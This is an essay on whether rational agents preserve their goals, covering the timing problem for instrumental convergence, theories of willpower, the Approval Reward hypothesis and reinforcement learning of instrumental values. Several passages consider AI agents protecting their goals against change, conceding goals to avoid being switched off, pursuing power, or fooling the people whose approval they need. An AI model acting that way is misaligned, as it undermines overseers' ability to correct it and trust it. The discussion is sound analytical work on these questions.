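Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply even to agents with pointless or terrible goals. Dropping a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because an agent can do everything the goal requires while it has the goal, and no longer needs to pursue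 it after dropping it.

In an example from *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, simplified by a critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it and wakes up with no interest in the wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she has never been instrumentally irrational, because she worked toward her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second. She is like the dieter who becomes consistent again by giving up on losing weight.

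### Can a foresighted agent let its end go?

The obvious reply is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she wants the wall to be blue, knows that it won't be unless she presses the button, and doesn't press it. In the critic's view, this is an ordinary failure to take a necessary means, and it doesn't matter that the consequence, an unpainted wall, comes only later.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means it needs. Marian would be making a mistake if she threw away her only brush on the first evening. But they think giving up the goal itself is an exception, because when the wall was left unpainted, she would not be failing at any goal she still had.

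That reason seems to prove too much. Suppose a man wants his children to be provided for after his death, and could easily buy life insurance but doesn't bother. By the time the money runs out, he is dead and has no goals, so he isn't failing to achieve any goal he has then. He was still irrational not to buy the insurance, given what he wanted. Southan and colleagues could reply that insurance is separate from the man's goal, whereas the means Marian lacks is her goal itself. But they would need to explain why that difference matters without appealing to when the failure happens, because the man's failure also comes after he has stopped having the goal.

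If Marian's desire for a blue wall has strength 10, pressing the button raises the chance of getting one from 0 to 0.9, and her dislike of pressing it has strength 1, then by the strength rule her net motivation to press is 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8. She will press it because she wants a blue wall, though she has no desire to keep her goals for their own sake.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes this point more generally when discussing the philosopher Totschnig. It argues that an agent that cares only about maximising some function will never choose an action it can predict would change that function, because it would then stop maximising what it now cares about. "Never" is too strong, because an agent might accept a new goal if people would otherwise switch it off for having the old one, or if the new goal would lead it to do the same things.

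A commenter called Petr suggested that the timing problem affects only very short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips in either of two ways, one of which will make it care about cakes instead of paperclips. If it counts only the paperclips it is about to make, it has no reason to prefer either way. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, and it could make ten a day for ten days, keeping its goal is worth 100 paperclips and losing it is worth 10.

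This depends on which values the agent uses to judge the future. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states the world will be in on successive days, let V₀ be the agent's values today, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the values it will have on those days. Another commenter contrasted an agent that maximises

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

with one that maximises

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

The first agent judges every future day by its present values, so it wants to keep them. The second judges each day by whatever it will value then, so if it could, it would immediately give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. Neither agent is indifferent to having its goals changed, and the commenter knew of no satisfying way to formalise one that is.

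Southan answered that the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness or on any particular utility function. He thought the disagreement was about what it means to have a goal. Another participant, Seth Herd, had pointed out that the argument seems to need goals without desires, and that telling your boss your goal is to finish a report when you have no desire to finish it is more like lying. Southan counts anything an agent pursues for its own sake as a final goal, and he doesn't assume that a superintelligence would care about its goals the way humans often do.

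Some human ends do fit the timing argument. Someone who books a restaurant for Saturday may want to eat there only if she still feels like it. If she has lost interest by Friday, nothing has gone wrong, and on Monday she had no reason to guard against losing it. But she would refuse a pill that would stop her caring about her daughter, because she wants her daughter to be safe whether or not she goes on wanting it. An agent would have little reason to preserve its ends if they were all like the restaurant booking, but it would have plenty of reason to if it wanted paperclips to exist whether or not it went on wanting them.

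Southan accepts much of this. He said in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and that the argument shows only that abandoning one isn't forbidden. He also found it plausible that AI systems will have values they want to protect, but noted that this is an extra assumption about the systems, whereas convergence is supposed to hold even for very alien minds.

If that is the claim, it doesn't support everything in the paper's abstract, according to which it is false that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them. An agent may tend to do something that rationality doesn't require. People who don't mind walking aren't required to take the shorter of two routes home, but most do. The prediction that an agent will preserve its goal requires the agent to have a motive, and a foresighted agent with an end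 like the paperclips has one. The timing problem doesn't undermine the prediction for such agents, though it shows that the prediction depends on the kind of ends they have as well as on their rationality.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) cites the timing paper in a footnote, alongside Gallow and Sharadin, as pushback against the argument from instrumental convergence, but doesn't discuss the paper. Thorstad's own objection to the argument is that a means to one of an agent's goals may not serve all of them together. This objection also applies to goal preservation. An agent might want to keep its goal of making paperclips and also want people to be able to correct it, and the button would then have a downside that Marian's didn't.

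For an agent with foresight and lasting ends, then, transfer explains goal preservation fairly well. Resistance becomes relevant if the protective step is itself unpleasant and the agent discounts hyperbolically. Suppose the effort of pressing the button has a disvalue of 4, and the wall, which will be finished three days later, has a value of 10. Ten days before she has to press it, Marian discounts these to about 0.36 and 0.71, so she plans to press. When the day comes, the effort counts for 4 and the wall for only 2.5, so she doesn't press the button, even though she still wants a blue wall and knows that she is about to stop wanting one.

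## Whether resisting a desire is a capacity of its own

When the day came, Marian most wanted to avoid the effort of pressing the button. A fairly natural assumption about action implies that she therefore couldn't have pressed it. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, discusses this assumption as the "Law of Desire", according to which a person who most desires to do something, and believes she is free to do it, will do it if she does anything intentionally at all.

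Suppose Sally is on a diet and is offered a slice of key lime pie. If she most wants to eat the pie, then by the Law of Desire she will eat it and won't try to stop herself. If she most wants to stay on her diet, she will leave the pie alone without any special effort. Willpower therefore seems either impossible or unnecessary. The puzzle concerns only synchronic self-control, resisting a desire at the moment when it is strongest. Ulysses's case isn't puzzling, because he had himself tied to the mast while he still preferred to be safe.

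According to the strength rule, an agent does whatever it is most motivated to do. This is a version of the Law of Desire. If people can resist what they most want, adding up their motives won't always predict what they do, and the transfer account is incomplete.

Some economists define preferences by choices, so that if Sally leaves the pie, she must have preferred to leave it. That would make the law true by definition. Watzl, in *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, objects that preferences should explain behaviour rather than summarise it. He treats the law as a hypothesis that could be false. This seems right, since we couldn't learn from a definition what happened in Sally's mind while she looked at the pie.

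### Thoughts, commands and attention

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith, the defender of the Humean theory, try to preserve the law. They discuss Frog and Toad, two characters from a children's story who can't stop eating cookies. Frog and Toad want health more than immediate pleasure, but the smell makes the pleasure more vivid, so at that moment they most want to eat. Then they find themselves thinking of the cookies as lumps of fat, and they no longer want any. They didn't produce this thought on purpose, so they needed no desire to produce it. For Kennett and Smith, synchronic self-control is a tendency to have such thoughts at the right time.

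Sripada objects that willpower feels like something we do. Frog might tell himself to squash the desire with all his might, which would be odd if he could only wait for a helpful thought.

Alfred Mele argues that people act on purpose when they control themselves. In his example, Ian is watching golf on television but thinks he should be painting the shed. He most wants to keep watching, but he can tell himself to get up while he watches. He habitually obeys his own commands, so he turns off the set.

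Ian's desire to watch golf gives him a reason not to give the command, since it threatens his viewing. According to Mele, Ian can still give the command if he is picturing his wife's surprise at the freshly painted shed and hardly thinking about the reasons to say nothing. But a single command doesn't explain prolonged resistance. In one of Sripada's examples, Mike wants to run away from a Labrador that is sniffing his feet, but he sits still for several minutes while the desire persists.

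Watzl gives attention a larger role. Christina has planned to go for a run and then eat a salad, but on her way home she passes a pastry shop and wants a cookie more. By shifting her attention, she can change which of her mental states has priority in guiding what she does. Suppose her desire for the cookie has a strength of 6 and her desire to run a strength of 5. If she attends to the run, it can determine where she walks even though neither strength has changed.

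If that is possible, the Law of Desire is false, but Christina hasn't used any special source of motivation. Watzl compares desires to the horses that pull a chariot, and says that for motivation there is "no more than horses". Christina resists with a capacity she uses all day, because attention also connects desires to actions when nothing is tempting us, as when someone reads a recipe and ignores the radio.

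Watzl thinks she can shift her attention intentionally, but what motivates her to do so if she prefers the cookie? One possible explanation is that preferring to eat the cookie differs from preferring to look at it. Her desire to run could have the strongest influence on where she looks even though it doesn't yet have the strongest influence on what she eats. This explanation resembles Mele's point about Ian, and it would fail if the desire for the cookie also controlled her attention, as strong cravings often seem to.

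### Willpower as a faculty

Holton thinks we need to add something. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he asks how people manage to keep their resolutions. A smoker who wants to give up soon but always prefers to smoke the next cigarette could go on like this forever, because one more cigarette never rules out giving up soon.

A Humean can solve this by attributing to her a strong desire to be resolute. If she resolves to stop on Monday, smoking that day would break her resolution, so she will stop if she wants to be resolute more than she wants the cigarette. Holton's main objection is that, on this account, people keep a resolution just because one desire is stronger than another, whereas keeping one usually feels like an effortful struggle. Choosing from a long menu can also take effort, but he thinks it feels different, and someone who breaks a resolution may feel ashamed in a way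 that someone who orders the wrong dish doesn't.

He also rejects the simpler proposal that we act on whichever of our desires and intentions is strongest. In his view, two people could have equally strong cravings and equally strong resolutions, and one could give in because she has less willpower. He describes willpower as a faculty for refusing to reconsider a resolution. The smoker can remind herself that she has given up, and why, without reconsidering whether to quit.

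Holton thinks we can often avoid developing a thought about cigarettes, even if we can't stop it from occurring to us. If I ask you not to think of the number two, you will fail, but you can easily avoid working out a long multiplication because it would take several steps. Talking yourself out of a resolution also takes several steps.

Holton cites Walter Mischel's experiments with children, who could ring a bell at any time to get one cookie or wait for an adult to come back and get two. Children did much worse if they could see either the one cookie or the two. Those who waited successfully covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. This is some evidence that not thinking about a reward helps, but it supports Watzl at least as well as Holton, because the sleeping child had nothing to resist. Holton accepts this, and says that such children needed willpower at first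 but not once their distractions had worked.

Former alcoholics are more likely to relapse when they are depressed, anxious or tired, and these states seem to weaken all of a person's resolutions. Holton bases his case for a separate faculty on this pattern. He thinks it is simpler to suppose that one ability has declined than that many desires have grown stronger at once.

But tiredness may simply make effort more unpleasant. If it makes everything that takes effort more unpleasant by the same amount, every effortful resolution becomes harder to keep, and we don't need a separate faculty to explain why. Holton himself thinks that people squeezing a handgrip in an experiment normally let go before their muscles give out, and would hold on for a few more seconds if offered enough money. He doesn't think this refutes his view, because how fast someone runs a mile also depends on both the reward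 and their fitness. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that willpower has something corresponding to fitness.

### Does willpower run down?

Early experiments seemed to show that resisting a desire is a capacity of its own. People who had made themselves eat radishes when chocolates were available gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. People who had suppressed their feelings during a film let go of a handgrip sooner. Psychologists called this ego depletion and explained it by saying that willpower is a limited resource that gets used up. Holton noted that very different tasks seemed to use the same resource, and that doing mathematical problems didn't seem to use it up.

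Large replications have since found little or no effect. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues published a test by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The difference between the depleted group and the control group was 0.04 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published another, by 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, which found a difference of 0.06. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small. The experiments Holton relied on were small, and he wrote before either replication was published.

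A faculty of willpower could still exist despite these results, since it need not tire after a short laboratory task. But depletion was the most specific evidence that resisting a desire draws on something other than desires and intentions. Without it, Holton has to rely more on how resistance feels and on the effects of moods and tiredness, both of which other accounts may be able to explain.

### More than one motivational system

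Sripada instead divides the mind into a deliberative system, which produces motives from reasons and judgments, and an emotional system, which produces them from emotions, drives and cravings. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, by the philosopher Julia Haas, describes how this would work for Sally. Her desire for the pie is her strongest throughout. Her judgment that she should avoid the pie is weaker, but it starts a regulatory process that stops her from acting on the desire.

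Sripada thinks a judgment can defeat a stronger desire by starting a regulatory process, whose power we shouldn't attribute to the judgment itself. In the same way, a child can stop several tonnes of machinery by pressing the emergency button on an escalator, because the brake provides the force. Only the deliberative system can start the regulatory process, so Sally's desire for the pie can't trigger it to block her diet.

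This explains more than ordinary weighing does, since Sally could resist for as long as the process kept running. It also fits familiar experiences, such as leaving an itch unscratched while it still itches, or keeping an arm in very cold water while wanting to pull it out. But we all sometimes eat the pie, which raises the question of what decides whether the regulatory process succeeds. In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas complains that Sripada gives no principle for settling conflicts between the two systems.

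She agrees with him that the mind contains several systems, but draws the opposite conclusion about willpower. She thinks computational models and evidence from neuroscience support a "winner-takes-all" rule, in which the systems compete and the winner determines the action. People then act on their strongest desire unless something goes wrong in carrying it out. She concludes that synchronic self-control is, strictly speaking, impossible.

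According to Haas, people can control desires that are very strong but not the strongest. They do this best if they understand how their motivation works and use the competition between desires to their advantage. For example, if Sally knows that looking at the pie will make her want it more, she could ask the waiter to take the cart away while her desire to stay on the diet is still slightly stronger. This may take skill and self-knowledge, but she still does what she most wants at every point.

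Having several systems doesn't by itself give an agent the capacity to resist a desire. A robot might have one program that plans routes, another that avoids obstacles, and a rule that gives control to whichever produces the higher score. On Haas's account, humans work in roughly this way too. To have what Sripada describes, the robot would also need a process that only one program could start and that could block the other program's actions even when they scored higher.

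### Self-control without approval

Many philosophers think that people exercise self-control only when they do what they judge to be better. In *Value-deflationist self-control*, Koi (2026) drops this condition and defines self-control as whatever a person does to keep her behaviour in line with her intention when another motive competes with it. Koi discusses Mele's example of Bruce, who joins his friends in breaking into a house against his better judgment. Bruce is frightened and has to control himself to keep from backing out.

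Koi adds cases in which people have no view about what is best. Andy has time to do either the laundry or the dishes, sees no reason to prefer either, and decides to do the dishes. On his way to the kitchen he feels like doing the laundry instead, but makes himself stick to the dishes. Koi thinks this can be harder than ordinary self-control, because Andy can't remind himself why the dishes are the better choice.

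Henden (2008), in *What is Self-Control?*, gives a reason to reject such a broad definition. In his view, self-control requires control over one's self, which he identifies with what one believes one has most reason to do. Bruce therefore controls his action but not himself. Henden allows that Bruce may be using willpower, which he regards as an independent source of motivation that isn't limited to keeping resolutions. Someone who never resolved to stop drinking can still use willpower to turn down an unexpected drink because he judges that he should.

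Koi's definition seems more useful for predicting behaviour. If a capacity keeps Bruce in the house, it makes him better at burglary whether or not we call it self-control. An agent with the same capacity could be better at acquiring resources even if it judged that it shouldn't acquire them.

Koi takes no position on the mechanism, so the definition leaves open whether resistance is a separate part of the mind. Holton's faculty could keep behaviour in line with an intention, and so could Watzl's attention. Even a simple program might count as having self-control if it finished a stored plan while another action had a higher score.

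### People who feel less temptation

Some people may be good at pursuing their goals because they have less to resist. *Saying "No" to Temptation* (Milyavskaya, Inzlicht and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes "want-to" goals, which people pursue because they find them enjoyable or important, from "have-to" goals, which they pursue because of shame, obligation or outside pressure. A goal can be both, as when someone studies medicine because she likes science and because her parents expect it.

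In the first study, 69 students with the goal of eating healthily rated their reasons for it. About a week later, they saw pictures of food flash up before unfamiliar Chinese characters and rated how pleasant the characters were. People's feelings about the food tend to affect these ratings even when they try to ignore it. Each extra point of want-to motivation (out of 7) went with ratings 0.12 points lower after unhealthy food and 0.16 points higher after healthy food, on a scale from −2 to 2. Have-to motivation had no clear effect.

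The second study used a word-sorting task with 137 students to estimate how much their answers reflected automatic liking for snacks and how much they reflected control. Students with more want-to motivation liked snacks slightly less, though this result was only just statistically significant. They showed no more control than other students. They also reported fewer obstacles to eating well, while students with more have-to motivation reported more.

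The third study followed 344 students, who each named three goals for the term. They reported their obstacles and effort after six weeks and their progress at the end of term.

| Goals students pursued more for this reason than their other goals | Obstacles | Effort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want-to | Fewer | No clear difference | More |
| Have-to | More | More | No clear difference |

A fourth study, which asked people about their desires as they went about their day, supported the same general picture.

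These results support the transfer account. People who want an end for its own sake seem to have weaker or less frequent competing desires, so they make more progress without trying harder. But the studies are correlational, so the causation may run the other way. For example, people who already dislike crisps may find it easier to enjoy healthy eating. Most participants in the first three studies were young women at university, and much of the evidence was self-reported.

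The results for have-to goals are evidence that effort helps. Students met more obstacles to these goals but also worked harder on them, and Milyavskaya and colleagues found that the two effects roughly cancelled out. That effort might be willpower in Holton's sense or just more motivation to do the work.

Have-to goals, such as filing a tax return, also resemble many convergent means. If the want-to results apply only to activities that people enjoy or value in themselves, we learn less from them about how agents pursue means they care about only for the sake of something else. But someone who saves money for a cause she loves may be less tempted to shop than someone who saves because her parents insist.

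### Approval as an immediate reward

A hypothesis in AI alignment research explains both why people carry out long plans and why resisting a desire feels special. It holds that the human brain has built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. One of these, Approval Reward, makes us feel good when someone we are paying attention to seems pleased with us. This reward then extends to what absent people would think if they could see us, so we can feel proud of following a rule when nobody is watching.

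On this hypothesis, someone saving for a car that she will buy in three months usually gets something pleasant now as well, because she is proud of her plan and tells her friends about it, or imagines telling them. Suppose the immediate unpleasantness of saving has a value of −4, the car has a value of 10, and she discounts hyperbolically, so that a ninety-day delay reduces the car's value to 10/91, or about 0.11. She won't save for the car alone. If saving also gives her immediate pride with a value of 5, the total is about 1.1, and she saves.

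The hypothesis also explains why we think of some desires as urges and others as what we really want. People often want sweets but wish they didn't, or dislike homework but wish they liked it. The desires we endorse are, roughly, the ones that would impress our friends and the people we admire if they could read our minds. Sticking to her diet may therefore give Sally immediate pride that eating the pie would not. If she resists the pie, one reward has outweighed another, even though the two desires feel as if they came from different sources.

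An AI system without anything like Approval Reward would have no such second source of desires about its own desires. It would want to keep an end only because keeping it would help achieve it. It might have several ends that conflicted, but it could divide its resources between them, like the agent with utility log X + log Y, without endorsing one and condemning another. It would choose actions for their effects on the future, including many that people would avoid for fear of disapproval. It would therefore pursue convergent means by default.

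The argument doesn't apply equally to every design. Programmers of an agent trained purely by reinforcement learning would have to build in something like Approval Reward, and nobody yet knows how to do that well. Language models learn from human writing and already show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces, but researchers disagree about how superficial it is and whether it would persist in more capable systems.

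One objection is that if the hypothesis can explain saving for a car, it can explain nearly anything people do, so it isn't clear what would count against it. Someone might save because she enjoys imagining the car or is anxious about having no money, rather than for approval. To test the hypothesis, we would need cases where approval and these other motives favour different actions, such as a plan someone keeps secret because everyone she admires would despise it.

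Another objection is that people do seek power fairly ruthlessly, and only seem not to because cooperating and having a good reputation are usually effective ways to get it. Some people certainly do seek prestige as a means to power. But the objection doesn't easily explain why someone leaves a tip in a restaurant she will never visit again. A defender of Approval Reward can say that she would feel bad about not tipping, even if she gained nothing by tipping.

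Approval might also be a useful shortcut rather than a built-in reward. When people can't work out all the consequences of an action, asking what their community would think of it may be an easy way to avoid mistakes. If so, an AI system with similar limits might learn to do the same without being programmed to. But a system that seeks approval only because it is useful might ignore it when it stops being useful, or find ways to fool the people whose approval it needs.

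The hardest cases for the hypothesis are sociopaths, who on this view have little or no Approval Reward. If Approval Reward were the only thing keeping an agent from planning effectively for its own long-term ends, sociopaths should be unusually good at such planning. Some may be, but many are impulsive. The example of the saver suggests why. Without her pride, the saver would stop saving rather than become a ruthless planner. An agent that doesn't discount the future would save without any pride, because 10 is more than 4.

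An agent without Approval Reward won't show convergent behaviour unless it has some other way to give enough weight to distant results. The hypothesis assumes that powerful AI systems will have one. This is plausible for systems built to carry out long plans, but less obvious for systems that have learned habits from rewards that came soon after their actions.

### What an artificial agent could lack

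The accounts differ in what they would require us to add to an agent that already has ends and beliefs about means.

| Account | What happens when someone resists | What an agent might lack |
|---|---|---|
| Kennett and Smith | A helpful thought changes her desires | The right habits of thought |
| Mele | She gives herself a command that she has enough motivation to give | Habits of obeying her own commands |
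| Holton | She uses willpower to avoid reconsidering | A faculty of willpower |
| Sripada | Her judgment starts a process that blocks the desire | The blocking process |
| Haas | She influences which desire wins, then acts on the strongest | Knowledge of her own motivation |
| Watzl | She shifts her attention | Flexible control of attention |
| Approval Reward | Immediate pride outweighs the temptation | That source of reward |

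Only Holton and Sripada make resistance a distinct part of the agent, though Henden's independent source of willpower would probably also count as one. An artificial agent could want an end, know the means and be motivated to take them, yet lack such a part. For Kennett and Smith, Mele and Haas, resistance comes from ordinary motivation together with suitable thoughts, habits or knowledge. An agent might lack those too, but more information or better training could be enough to supply them.

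Watzl's view is harder to classify. It appeals to attention, which is something more than desire and belief, so it conflicts with a transfer account that mentions only those two. But an agent that couldn't control its attention would have trouble with many tasks that involve no temptation, so we would probably notice the defect long before we tested its willpower.

Approval Reward is an ordinary motivation with an unusual source. Without it, the saver who discounts steeply would give up her plan, but a patient planner would keep its plan and might pursue it by means that most people would be ashamed of.

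The evidence suggests, though not decisively, that people resist desires through ordinary motivation rather than a separate faculty. The depletion experiments have mostly failed to replicate, and people who want their goals for their own sake seem to succeed partly by being tempted less. Humans may still have the blocking process Sripada describes, because people do seem able to hold still while strongly wanting to move. But even if he is right, the process would be useful only to an agent whose strongest desire at the moment can differ from its judgment of what is best, so a chess program that always plays the move it rates highest would have no use for it.

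## How reinforcement learning gives value to means

A chess program that plays the move it rates highest needs a way to rate moves. Programmers can write the ratings by hand or leave them to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when things go well, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. Niv's *Reinforcement learning in the brain* describes the same theory as a framework for analysing how animals and people make decisions. Most useful actions bring no immediate reward, so a learner has to find out which ones lead to reward later and learn to value them as means.

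### Learning that a key is worth fetching

Suppose an agent in a small maze fetches a key, which takes it to a chest, and opening the chest gives it a reward of 1. Fetching the key gives no reward. The agent stores an estimate of how good it is to be at the key and another of how good it is to be at the chest. A method called temporal-difference learning corrects these estimates with experience. When the agent moves from a state s to the next state s′ and receives a reward r, it replaces its old estimate V(s) with

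V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the error, meaning how much better things turned out than the agent had estimated. The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time. The discount γ reduces value by the same factor for each further step away. This is exponential discounting, so it causes no preference reversals.

Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let both estimates start at 0. In the first round, the agent learns nothing at the key, because there is no reward there and it doesn't yet value the chest. It then opens the chest, gets a reward of 1, and raises its estimate for the chest halfway, to 0.5. In the second round, the key leads to a chest the agent values at 0.5. Discounted, that is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the agent raises its estimate for the key halfway from 0 to 0.45, which is 0.225.

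| Round | Value of the key | Value of the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| After many rounds | 0.9 | 1 |

The results agree with the strength rule. If the chest were worth 2, the key's value would settle at 1.8, and if the key led to the chest only half the time, its value would fluctuate around 0.45. The agent values the key more if the chest is worth more or the key is more likely to lead to it.

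But the agent doesn't need a belief about what keys are for. Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* calls this way of learning "caching", because it stores one number for the long-run value of a situation or action, without the particular outcomes behind it. Our agent has stored 0.9 for the key, and that number doesn't refer to a chest. Philosophers usually describe motivational transfer as starting from a desire and a belief. Here, a history of keys leading to chests takes the place of the belief.

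A cached value is also a separate state. Someone could erase the agent's estimate for the chest and leave its estimate for the key untouched, so the key's value is more than a desire for the chest under another description, which is all it would be on Smith's view. Treating the two values as separate doesn't lead to double counting, because the key's 0.9 already includes what the chest contributes.

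Something similar happens in animals. As they learn, the response of their dopamine neurons moves from a reward to whatever predicts it. And if a light has regularly come on before food, animals will learn to press a lever just to turn on the light, even if no food arrives while they are learning to press it.

### When the chest becomes worthless

Suppose that, once the values have settled, someone empties all the chests for good. An agent that plans would store the facts that keys lead to chests and that chests contain rewards. If it learned that the chests were empty, it would infer that keys no longer lead to a reward and immediately stop fetching them. An agent that relies on cached values has to learn this by opening empty chests.

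| Rounds with an empty chest | Value of the key | Value of the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.063 |

The first empty chest doesn't change the value of the key, because the agent updated that value before opening the chest. If the agent could do something else worth 0.5, it would fetch the key three more times before switching. It would then have no new experience of the key, so the key's value would stay at 0.45. If the value of the other activity later fell to 0.4, the agent would go back to fetching keys.

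Psychologists have tested rats for this difference. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then go to a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive by feeding the rats beforehand or by making them ill after eating the pellets. Finally, they give the rats the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing it brings.

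According to Daw and colleagues' review of these experiments, moderately trained rats press the lever much less if they no longer want the food, as a planner would. After extensive training, they keep pressing. If experimenters damage the dopamine supply to one region of the brain (the dorsolateral striatum), even extensively trained rats press less when they no longer want the food. Damage to certain other regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex, makes moderately trained rats press as if the food were still good. This is fairly strong evidence that rats have both ways of valuing an action and can use either without the other.

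The overtrained rat resembles the person who keeps wanting batteries for a broken torch. Its motivation to press came from its desire for food but now persists without it. If the rat could be exploring or resting instead, pressing interferes with that. So motivational transfer can create the desires that an agent later needs to resist. The simple transfer account leaves this out because, on that account, the desire for the means goes away when the end does.

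### Animals that would not let go

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials, and by 1961 they had worked with over 6,000 animals from 38 species. They rewarded the animals with food and usually succeeded. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures.

One was a raccoon that had to put coins in a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin but had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the box and pull it out again before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins for each piece of food, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, even though it earned the raccoon no food.

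The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for one reward. The pigs did this quickly at first. After weeks or months, they started dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along with their snouts and tossing them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't get enough to eat during the day. The Brelands thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the problem worse.

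This fits poorly with the rule that the more an agent wants an end, the more it will want the means. A hungrier pig presumably wanted food more, and carrying the coins straight to the bank was still the fastest way to get it, but the pig spent less time doing this and more time rooting.

The Brelands called the pattern "instinctive drift". Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can remove a crayfish's shell, and pigs root for their food. Once a coin had become closely connected with food, the animals treated it as they would naturally treat food. On this interpretation, the coin acquired value as a means, but it also prompted built-in behaviour that made it less useful.

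The reports are anecdotes from trainers, without control groups, and the Brelands chose them from a much larger number of attempts. But the same problem appeared in pig after pig, and also in chickens. About a fifth of the chickens that were supposed to peck plastic capsules off a slide started dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor instead. Other chickens learned to swing a toy baseball bat from inside a cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball all over the field, and the Brelands had to put the cage back. The cage kept the birds on task without requiring them to resist anything, as the ropes did for Ulysses.

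### Walking away from food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, ran a more controlled test. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight alley with a food cup that moved whenever the chick did. For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so they could reach the food only by walking away from it. If a chick 20 centimetres from the cup walked 10 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 20 centimetres away, leaving a gap of 30. If the chick instead walked 20 centimetres away from the cup, the cup caught up with it. For the other half, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it.

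In each half, some chicks saw only the cup move, while others saw everything in view move with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each.

| What moved | Success when chicks had to walk away | Success when chicks had to walk towards the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in view | 22% | 94% |
| Only the cup | 35% | 99% |

Afterwards, Hershberger turned the machinery off. The chicks that had been failing reached the cup in at least 97% of trials, so they could walk well and still wanted the food.

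Not understanding how the cup worked doesn't explain the chicks' behaviour very well. Most of the chicks that saw only the cup move learned to go to the right place, which Hershberger had marked with glittery tape. They then got worse because they began turning round too early to look for the food, and once they were facing the cup they chased it away.

The most successful chick in the harder condition reached the food in 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the alley with its head up, apparently looking at the wall above the cup, and lowered its head only when the tape was in front of it. Whenever it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup like the others. Its behavior resembles that of the children in Mischel's experiments who covered their eyes, and fits Watzl's idea that we control ourselves by controlling our attention. But this was only one chick, and sidestepping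 may have worked for it by accident.

Hershberger himself attributed the chicks' behaviour to an automatic process rather than to giving in to an urge. He thought that an animal controls what it sees rather than what its muscles do. A chick that wants a cup to look bigger moves in whatever way normally makes things look bigger. When the apparatus reversed the effect of walking, this process drove the chick further and further from its goal. Others have interpreted the same behaviour as a conflict between two ways of learning.

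### A pull towards whatever predicts food

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) discuss both the Brelands' animals and Hershberger's chicks in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*. They distinguish instrumental learning, which is learning what to do to get a reward, from Pavlovian learning, which is learning what predicts a reward. Pavlovian learning comes with fixed responses, such as approaching and pecking. These responses are often useful because things that predict food are usually near it.

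Experimenters can arrange for an animal to lose food by responding to a signal that predicts it. For example, a light comes on, and food follows unless the pigeon pecks at the light. Pigeons peck at it anyway because it predicts food, and they lose some of their meals.

In Dayan and colleagues' model, the bird learns a value of 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking. It also learns v, the average amount of food it gets when the light comes on, and v adds to its tendency to peck. A number ω between 0 and 1 sets how much weight this pull has against the learned values. The chance that the bird holds back is then

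σ(μ × [(1 − ω) × (value of holding back − value of pecking) − ω × v])

where μ is how consistently the bird chooses the stronger tendency, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. With μ at 5 and no Pavlovian pull, the bird would hold back over 99% of the time. If ω is 0.2, it settles at about 95%. If ω is 0.8, it settles at about 38%, which is worse than the 50% it started with before it had learned anything.

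When the bird holds back more often, food follows the light more often, so the light attracts it more strongly and partly undermines its success. The model can also account for the hungry pigs. If food is worth twice as much to the animal, everything in the square brackets doubles, which helps the animal hold back only if the pull is weak to begin with. An animal with ω at 0.2 then holds back more often, but one with ω at 0.8 does so slightly less often, about 34% of the time instead of 38%.

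Whether an agent needs something like self-control can depend on how it is built as well as on how many things it wants. Dayan and colleagues give the Pavlovian system the same goals as the instrumental one, but suppose it has only a small, rigid set of actions for achieving them. The pigeon in their model therefore wants only food, and wanting food is what pulls it toward the action that loses it the food. A program that simply compares the chances of success has no such pull. The pigeon is a problem for the argument that an agent with one end has nothing to resist because temptation requires a desire for something else.

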